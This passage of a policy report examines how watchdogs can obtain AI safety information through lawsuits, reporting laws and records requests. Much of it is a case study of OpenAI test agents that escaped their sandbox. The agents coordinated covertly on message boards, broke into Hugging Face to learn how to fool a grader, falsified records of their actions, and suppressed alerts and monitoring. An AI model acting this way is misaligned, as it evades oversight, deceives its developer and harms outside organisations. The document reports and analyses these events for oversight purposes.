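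The guidance is only advice, and it doesn't make anything public. The company can still ask NHTSA to keep what it receives confidential. But a regulator that has seen the evidence can open an investigation or order a recall without waiting for the lawsuit to finish.

Lawyers in AI cases can write the same clause without any official guidance. It could name the California attorney general, OES, New York's DIGIT office and CAISI. A watchdog in touch with the injured person's lawyers should suggest the clause before they agree to a protective order, because changing the order later requires the other side's consent or a judge's approval.

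### What Musk v. OpenAI made public

Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging that they had abandoned their charitable mission in order to enrich insiders. The case went to a jury in Oakland, California, in spring 2026. Musk's lawyers used evidence about safety to argue that OpenAI had stopped behaving like a charity.

The Verge (2026) kept a list of the exhibits as they came out. The evidence made public before and during the trial included:

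- Exhibit 5, a June 2015 email exchange in which Altman proposed an AI lab to Musk and wrote that "safety should be a first-class requirement", as quoted by The Verge
- emails between Altman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist
- entries from the diary of Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president
- texts between Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta.

The testimony contained more about safety practice. On May 7 the jury heard from Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee, and from a former board member who had voted to fire Altman, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Campbell said that OpenAI had become more focused on products, and that Microsoft had released GPT-4 in India through its Bing search engine before OpenAI's Deployment Safety Board had evaluated it (NeuronFeed, *Musk lawsuit puts OpenAI safety practices under legal scrutiny*). This release was one of the warning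 signs that led the board to fire Altman briefly in 2023, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

In 2024, a former employee had told *The New York Times* about the Indian release, so the trial mainly added sworn testimony to a known story. It also gave OpenAI a chance to respond. When its lawyers questioned Campbell, she agreed that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than that of xAI, Musk's company.

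Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026) found no smoking-gun document after two weeks of evidence. The jury sided with OpenAI, and Musk said he would appeal, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). The exhibits are useful for checking what OpenAI's founders promised, but they are a poor source on how the company tests its current models because the dispute was about its mission and structure.

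### Suits over harm to chatbot users

People who say a chatbot harmed them or a relative often already have the best evidence before they sue. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had killed himself, sued OpenAI in San Francisco. Their complaint quotes long passages from his conversations with ChatGPT, which the family had found on his phone. A watchdog can read these passages without waiting for discovery, though a complaint contains only what the plaintiffs chose to quote.

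The conversations can't show what OpenAI knew about such risks or what it decided to do about them. A plaintiff needs the company's test results, internal warnings and records of similar complaints to show that. These are the documents most likely to be covered by a protective order.

By November 2026 at least eight states were suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT users, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT and will keep improving it. Florida's complaint, filed on June 1, runs to more than 80 pages and makes ten claims, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

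The Florida case also matters to watchdogs because the state's Sunshine in Litigation Act forbids its courts to issue orders that conceal a "public hazard", and lets news organisations and others affected challenge such orders. OpenAI could argue that a chatbot isn't the kind of hazard the Act covers, but someone seeking sealed safety records still has an argument that most states don't offer.

### California's suit against OpenAI

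California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on November 16, 2026, in San Francisco Superior Court. The California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, with their usual safeguards deliberately removed. It also alleges that the company broke its own internal policies and missed signs, weeks before the Hugging Face attack, that agents had escaped. California calls OpenAI's public assurances misleading and its testing a public nuisance.

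These are allegations, and OpenAI disputes how they portray the company. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Pusateri also pointed to the technical and independent reports that OpenAI has published since July.

The complaint has already revealed that OpenAI told the attorney general's office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Members of Congress had asked for a similar count in August but did not get it. OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 of the incidents, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026), or 28, according to Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI, Alleging 80+ Agent Escapes and Breaches at Government Agencies* (2026). Either way, more than 50 remain undisclosed.

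California says that OpenAI answered its earlier subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, reports the state's claim that this obstructed its investigation. In the lawsuit, the state can ask for the same material again and have the judge rule on each refusal. Its requests could reach:

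- a list of all the incidents, with dates, models and systems affected
- the agents' logs and instructions
- monitoring alerts, and records of who saw them
- emails about the decision to test without the usual safeguards
- the internal policies that OpenAI allegedly broke
- unredacted copies of its messages to the organisations its agents affected.

OpenAI could object to some of this as too broad or legally privileged, particularly any review its lawyers ordered. California could also question the company's engineers and managers in depositions.

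None of this would automatically become public. The Ninth Circuit's test doesn't bind a state court, but California has its own rules on sealing. To seal a record, a judge must find an interest in secrecy that overrides the public's right of access, and must seal no more than necessary. These rules don't cover documents filed only in a dispute over discovery. A watchdog should therefore look for evidence attached to a request for an injunction or used at trial.

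The state is asking for court-ordered changes, repayment of improperly gained money, and up to $2,500 from each defendant for every violation. If the two sides settle early, most of the evidence may never reach the court's files. A watchdog could write to Bonta's office now and ask that any settlement require publication of the incident list. An attorney general has less reason to accept secrecy than a private plaintiff who needs money for medical bills.

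### Cases that nobody can bring

Someone must be able to sue before discovery can begin. A private plaintiff in federal court must show a real injury, and a watchdog's wish to know what happened isn't enough. If an agent escapes inside a developer's own network and does no damage elsewhere, only a public prosecutor is likely to have a case. Twenty incomplete visa applications would also be unlikely to support a claim for damages.

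Lawsuits are also slow. Almost four years passed between Melton's death and the first GM recall, and an AI developer may replace a model several times in that period. Old records could still show whether managers ignored warnings, but by the time a judge releases them, they might contain little about the model people are using.

### When the company subpoenas its critics

Developers can also use discovery against a watchdog. In 2025, while California's legislature was debating SB 53, OpenAI sent subpoenas to Encode, a small non-profit that supported the bill, and to its general counsel, Nathan Calvin. OpenAI was defending itself against Musk's lawsuit at the time, and Encode had filed a brief supporting some of his arguments. *OpenAI #15*, a post by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, reproduces the requests.

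Several of the requests concerned possible links between Encode and Musk. Others were much broader, covering the identity of every Encode funder, all documents about OpenAI's governance, and all documents and communications about SB 53. Calvin said the SB 53 request covered private messages with legislators, students and former OpenAI employees.

OpenAI also subpoenaed the Midas Project and its founder, Tyler Johnston, who said they had no part in Musk's case. Johnston said that answering would have meant listing every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public they had spoken to about OpenAI's restructuring.

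Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that the company wanted to know who was funding groups that had sided with Musk and whether they were coordinating with its competitors. He called subpoenas a routine step and said lawyers normally start with broad wording and then negotiate. He added that the company hadn't opposed SB 53.

OpenAI had a fair reason to ask whether Musk was paying for Encode's brief, but that doesn't explain its request about SB 53, which covered documents with no connection to Musk. Negotiating over such requests is common, but even negotiating with a company of OpenAI's size takes a lawyer and time, and Encode had three full-time employees. The request could also scare off sources who had expected their messages to stay private.

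Calvin objected in writing and didn't hand over the private communications. Under the federal rules, someone outside a case generally has up to 14 days to object to a subpoena for documents, or less if the documents are due sooner. Once they object, they don't have to produce the disputed material unless a judge orders it. A watchdog should find a lawyer before it files anything in a developer's lawsuit. It should also decide in advance how long to keep notes that identify its sources, because it can't safely delete them once a subpoena arrives.

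## Testing the tools on the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

In the six weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the public learned a great deal about the attack. Almost all of this information came out because the companies involved chose to publish it, not through a petition, a reporting law, a records request or a lawsuit.

### What outsiders learned, and from whom

Hugging Face published the first account, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), on July 16. It described a weekend intrusion by an autonomous AI agent system, which had reached some internal datasets and login credentials. The company had reconstructed the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events and reported it to law enforcement, but it didn't know which model was responsible.

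Five days later OpenAI (2026) announced that the attackers were its own models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one. They had been taking a hacking test called ExploitGym, with the usual safeguards against cyberattacks switched off. OpenAI wrote that the models had broken in to get the test's answers, and that its own security team had discovered the unusual activity. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) and other press reports that day relied mainly on the two companies' statements.

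More details followed over the next two weeks. On July 28 OpenAI added that the agents had used accounts on four other services, and that the unreleased model was a research prototype it had never planned to sell. Hugging Face published a technical post-mortem at about the same time. Fortune (2026) quoted Adrien Carreira, who worked on the post-mortem, as saying the agent "wasn't trying to break things". On August 5, OpenAI staff told the Black Hat security conference that agents had been leaving each other messages since May.

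The fullest accounts came out on August 26. OpenAI published a 37-page technical report that listed several warnings it had missed:

- In late May, an internal team noticed agents messaging each other and reaching the internet without permission.
- On June 27, a monitoring tool raised an alert. The staff on call traced it to the hacking test but advised that the test didn't need to stop.
- On July 5, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service, and shut it down. Hacking tests resumed on July 7, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

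The report also makes clear that OpenAI did not catch the attack itself. Hugging Face had shut the agents out by July 13. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on July 17, but only as a customer worried about its own data. OpenAI's security alert came on July 19 and concerned activity inside its own network. OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on July 20, after finding Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files.

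The same day, METR and Redwood Research published the 91-page *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They reported that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work alone had found a shared message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. They already had the test's answers, but wrongly believed that an automated grader would check how they got them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grader worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI's July account of the motive was therefore wrong, or at least incomplete.

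### What METR and Redwood could examine

Two METR employees and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They read the contents of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. They also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. METR took no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for the analysis.

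OpenAI chose the material, at first supplying about 285 transcripts that it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When the investigators pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back and gave them a much larger set. METR checked a sample of 100 messages and estimated that the larger set covered a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board during the attack.

The terms, which METR published, left out a good deal:

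- **Dates.** OpenAI set the period as June 26 to July 13. This excluded the warnings in May and the following week, when agents took over part of OpenAI's own research network.
- **Systems.** The investigators couldn't search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves or run the unreleased model, which OpenAI had shut down.
- **Questions.** They agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation or its planned fixes, or whether the attack was part of a wider pattern.
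- **Publication.** OpenAI could remove any non-public information. It limited direct quotations of the agents' reasoning to thirty, though METR's private report had contained more than 100.

METR wrote that, except where it noted otherwise, OpenAI had removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions. It also admitted that it had worried a harsh report might discourage other developers from inviting outside investigators in, and that this affected some of its decisions about drafting and redactions. The investigators say they stand by their findings, but a regulator wouldn't face this pressure because it wouldn't depend on invitations from developers.

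An ODI information request differs from METR's arrangement with OpenAI mainly in that the regulator sets the questions. NHTSA chose what to ask Tesla about pedal errors, and Tesla had to answer. An AI regulator with the same power could have asked who saw the June alert and why the tests continued. METR could ask OpenAI for more data, and OpenAI often agreed, but METR couldn't require it to.

The invited investigators did have some advantages. They began work eight days after OpenAI's first notice, saw the agents' raw reasoning and could question the people who had collected the data. They published their findings within a month, whereas NHTSA can spend years on a case and the public may see only the questions it asks.

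A regulator would also have faced one of METR's biggest problems. Many transcripts were far too long for people to read in full, so the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, do much of the reading. They found errors in its work and couldn't rule out that it had sometimes misled them.

### Complaints and requests to investigate

ChatGPT users couldn't have filed complaints about the attack because they couldn't see it. Hugging Face was the only outsider known to have noticed the attack as it happened, and it could describe the damage but not identify the developer. Its report still reached the public sooner than anything a government tool produced.

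Outsiders found another case because the agents left their messages on a public website. In spring 2026, OpenAI agents took over DseWiki, a German programming site, and used it as a message board. The Nightingale Collective, a research group, counted more than 18,000 posts there, according to Euronews (2026). A watchdog can search for public posts like these without anyone's permission.

Incident databases were less reliable. The OECD's monitor created two entries for the DseWiki incident, so a count of entries would include it twice. Both entries have AI-generated summaries and give the wrong year. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates the start of the incident to May 2023, while OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dates it to spring 2024.

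Anyone could ask an attorney general to investigate the Hugging Face attack, though no attorney general had to reply. Officials acted anyway, starting with the letter from fifteen states on August 3, but most of what they have obtained since is confidential. The public statements weren't always accurate. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* says that OpenAI "released" an experimental model in July, but OpenAI was testing the model internally and never released it.

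### Whether California's reporting law applied

The attack caused no reported deaths or injuries, and the damage was far below a billion dollars. It could therefore count as a critical safety incident only under SB 53's fourth category, in which a model deceives its developer. Assuming the models were large enough for the law to cover, the attack had to meet four conditions to qualify.

1. **The model used deceptive techniques against its developer.** Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, considered this arguable in July, when nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the agents had tried to hide anything. METR's report later supplied much better evidence. Agents had looked for ways to alter the records of their own actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contained some falsified entries. All the falsification METR found was small in scale, and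 much of it was experimental.
2. **It did so to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.** The agents wanted to deceive a grader that they thought would read their records. That looks like monitoring, though OpenAI could argue that a test's marking scheme is something different. The grader didn't actually make the check they feared, but the condition seems to concern what the model was trying to do.
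3. **This happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit the behavior.** ExploitGym tests hacking, not whether models will deceive OpenAI. Arnold and Llerena thought the attack arguably met this condition too.
4. **The way it happened demonstrated a materially higher catastrophic risk.** Arnold and Llerena considered this the hardest condition to meet. Nearly every improvement in a model's abilities raises the risk a little, and this attack was a long way from mass casualties.

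The third condition doesn't exempt every safety test, though some accounts read it that way. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* says the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, and covers only incidents that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm. This overlooks the deception category. Some of the agents' unauthorized messaging also began in training runs, which weren't evaluations.

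The attack arguably met the fourth condition. The law's definition of catastrophic risk includes large-scale harm from unsupervised cyberattacks. The condition depends on what the incident demonstrates about that risk, so the incident need not itself have been a catastrophe. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls the attack a "warning shot" and evidence that capable agents could take dangerous actions nobody had directed.

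OpenAI could answer that the model was never for sale, that it was running without normal safeguards, that the company has since locked it away, and that no hospital or power grid was involved. These are good reasons to think this model poses little danger now, but weaker reasons to think the incident revealed no new risk.

Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at OES, told a legislative hearing on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local. That was 16 days before METR published its evidence of falsified records. Politico also reported that the incident fell outside the state's rules, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. Arnold and Llerena thought it was unclear whether the rules covered the incident.

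The first three conditions look likely to be met on the August evidence, so the dispute is mainly about the fourth. That condition is a poor basis for a reporting duty because, as Arnold and Llerena point out, officials often can't tell whether a model deceived anyone, or how much the risk has risen, until they have the information a report is supposed to give them.

A report under California's SB 53 would have been due around August 4, 15 days after OpenAI linked its agents to the attack. It could have been shorter than OpenAI's public notice of July 21, and only officials would have had a right to see it. New York's shorter deadline wasn't yet in force. A similar Illinois law, SB 315, uses the same definition as SB 53.

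A broader law could have made much more difference if it had required developers to report within 15 days whenever an agent escaped its limits, even if the agent harmed nobody. OpenAI's team noticed agents on the internet in late May, so a report would have been due by about June 10, a month before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's own managers did not understand the warning, and nobody can know whether officials would have.

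### Records requests and lawsuits

A FOIA request couldn't cover OpenAI's logs, but it could cover whatever the companies had sent to federal agencies. Hugging Face had reported the attack to law enforcement, and an OpenAI spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had also communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, KQED reported. An agency that received a request on July 22 would have had to decide on it by August 19, a week before the technical reports came out. But an agency with an open investigation could have withheld most of the records under Exemption 7.

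Hugging Face had been harmed and could probably have sued, but it worked with OpenAI on the investigation, and its chief executive publicly thanked the company. California sued OpenAI in November after its own investigation, calling the attack "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*). The state can now demand the internal records that METR agreed not to examine, but the public may never see them.

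This table sets the five tools beside the voluntary reports:

| Tool | Was it available? | What it could produce | Who would see it | How soon |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| User complaints | Yes, but in practice only Hugging Face had evidence | An account of the attack that didn't identify the developer | Everyone, because Hugging Face published it | July 16 |
| Request to investigate | Yes, with no right to a reply | Official letters, then subpoenas for internal records | Mainly investigators; the public saw some of the questions | First letter August 3, first subpoena August 20 |
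| Compulsory report in California | Officials said no; the law is arguable | A date, a short description and the reasons it qualified | State officials | About August 4 |
| Records request | Yes, for the government's copies | The companies' notices to agencies, probably redacted | The requester, who could publish them | Decision due August 19 at the earliest; records probably much later |
| Lawsuit | Yes, for Hugging Face or a state | Internal emails, logs and sworn testimony | The two sides; the public sees what they file unsealed | Complaint on November 16, evidence later |
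| Voluntary reports | Yes, at OpenAI's discretion | Two reports totalling 128 pages | Everyone | August 26 |

### A model incident report

A watchdog reading those 128 pages still has to hunt for basic facts. A crash report under the Standing General Order puts them in fixed fields, which makes it possible to compare one company's crash with another's. An AI incident report could do the same. Here is a short version, filled in from the August reports and OpenAI's July updates:

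| Field | Entry for the Hugging Face incident |
| --- | --- |
| Developer | OpenAI |
| Models and versions | An internal research model, which ran about 95% of the agents involved, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which ran about 5% |
| Testing or public use | Internal testing |
| Safeguards | Filters against cyberattacks switched off |
| What the agents were authorized to do | Solve hacking exercises in an isolated system, without direct internet access or contact with other agents |
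| What they did | Exchanged messages, reached the internet and broke into another company |
| Systems affected | Dozens of Hugging Face servers, accounts on four other services, and OpenAI's research network |
| Time to detection | Nine days from the first commands on Hugging Face's servers (July 11) to OpenAI's discovery of the link (July 20) |
| Earlier warnings | Late May, June 27 and July 5 |
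| Severity | No reported injuries; administrator-level access; some internal data and four private code repositories taken |
| Concealment | Some agents falsified records of their actions |
| Total use | Tens of thousands of agents in the test; about 1,200 used the message board and 700 joined the attack |

The field for testing or public use would have prevented the mistake in Pennsylvania's announcement. The field for authorized actions matters because these agents had permission to hack, but only inside the exercise. Without that field, a reader can't tell an agent that broke its limits from one that followed a reckless instruction. The report should therefore attach the instructions. Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI's report didn't include them.

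The definition of detection time must specify the start and end dates, because otherwise a company can choose flattering ones. OpenAI took one day from the alert on July 19 to link its agents to the Hugging Face incident, but 55 days from the first unauthorized internet access on May 26 to understand how serious the problem was.

Total use is the equivalent of mileage, which crash reports still lack. Seven hundred agents out of tens of thousands is at most about 7%, but that rate comes from one unusually difficult test. To compare developers, a regulator would need the number of agent runs with similar tools and safeguards, and preferably their total length, since one run may last minutes and another days. OpenAI, which made METR leave out some numbers about transcript length, might call such figures trade secrets. A range, such as 10,000 to 100,000 runs, would protect most of the secret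 and still give outsiders a rough rate.

The developer should file what it knows within days and correct the form later. OpenAI, for example, would have needed to change its explanation of the motive. Questions about causes can wait for a longer report. According to The Decoder, METR wants investigators to ask whether particular training runs taught the model to misbehave and whether the developer's fixes would work, but accepts that the answers could take weeks or months.

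### Whether voluntary reports are enough

The August reports are the best evidence that they might be. OpenAI published its findings 36 days after admitting responsibility, while NHTSA's defect investigations usually take far longer. US law probably didn't require OpenAI to publish anything, yet it disclosed embarrassing facts, including the staff decision in June to let the test continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led with these missed warnings. No existing incident reporting law would have given the public that much detail.

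Some companies have also disclosed incidents that outsiders might never have discovered. On July 20, the day before its Hugging Face notice, OpenAI described another unreleased model that had escaped its test system and posted to the code-sharing site GitHub. KQED recounts an Anthropic test from April in which a researcher challenged an early version of its Mythos model to break out of an isolated system. The model broke out and then found a way onto the wider internet, which the researcher had not asked it to do. Anthropic and Meta disclosed breakouts within days of OpenAI's July notice, and Anthropic later reported its visa applications itself.

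The Hugging Face attack was a poor test of whether OpenAI would volunteer bad news. Hugging Face had already disclosed the attack publicly, reported it to law enforcement, and found one of OpenAI's server names in its investigation, so OpenAI probably couldn't have stayed silent for long.

OpenAI handled the DseWiki incident differently. *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (Seetharaman and Satter, September 4) reported that OpenAI officials had known about the incident for weeks but kept it quiet. OpenAI confirmed it only after that story appeared, according to *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026). The company therefore probably knew about DseWiki when it published its August report on a very similar case. METR's investigation couldn't have revealed the incident because it covered nothing before June 26.

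OpenAI kept publishing cases in the autumn. According to Boone, it disclosed in early October that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring. But by November the public had seen only about a third of the losses of control that OpenAI had reported to California's attorney general, and OpenAI had chosen which ones to publish. It may have picked the most serious cases, the least embarrassing, or the ones it finished investigating first. Outsiders can't tell, so they can't use the published cases to judge whether the problem is getting worse.

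Voluntary reporting can also hurt the companies that do it. In its lawsuit, California quotes OpenAI's October disclosure as evidence against the company. Arnold and Llerena warn that developers who volunteer information attract more scrutiny than those who say little. Lawyers for a competing developer could reasonably advise it to publish less.

A compulsory report would reduce that disadvantage, because every developer would have to admit the same kinds of incident. It wouldn't need to be as detailed as the August reports. Even the short form above, if required for every escape, would have put DseWiki on the record and shown how many cases OpenAI had left out. Companies could still publish more and invite investigators in. OpenAI's leaders opposed California's earlier and stricter bill, SB 1047, but the company has since asked the state to strengthen SB 53.
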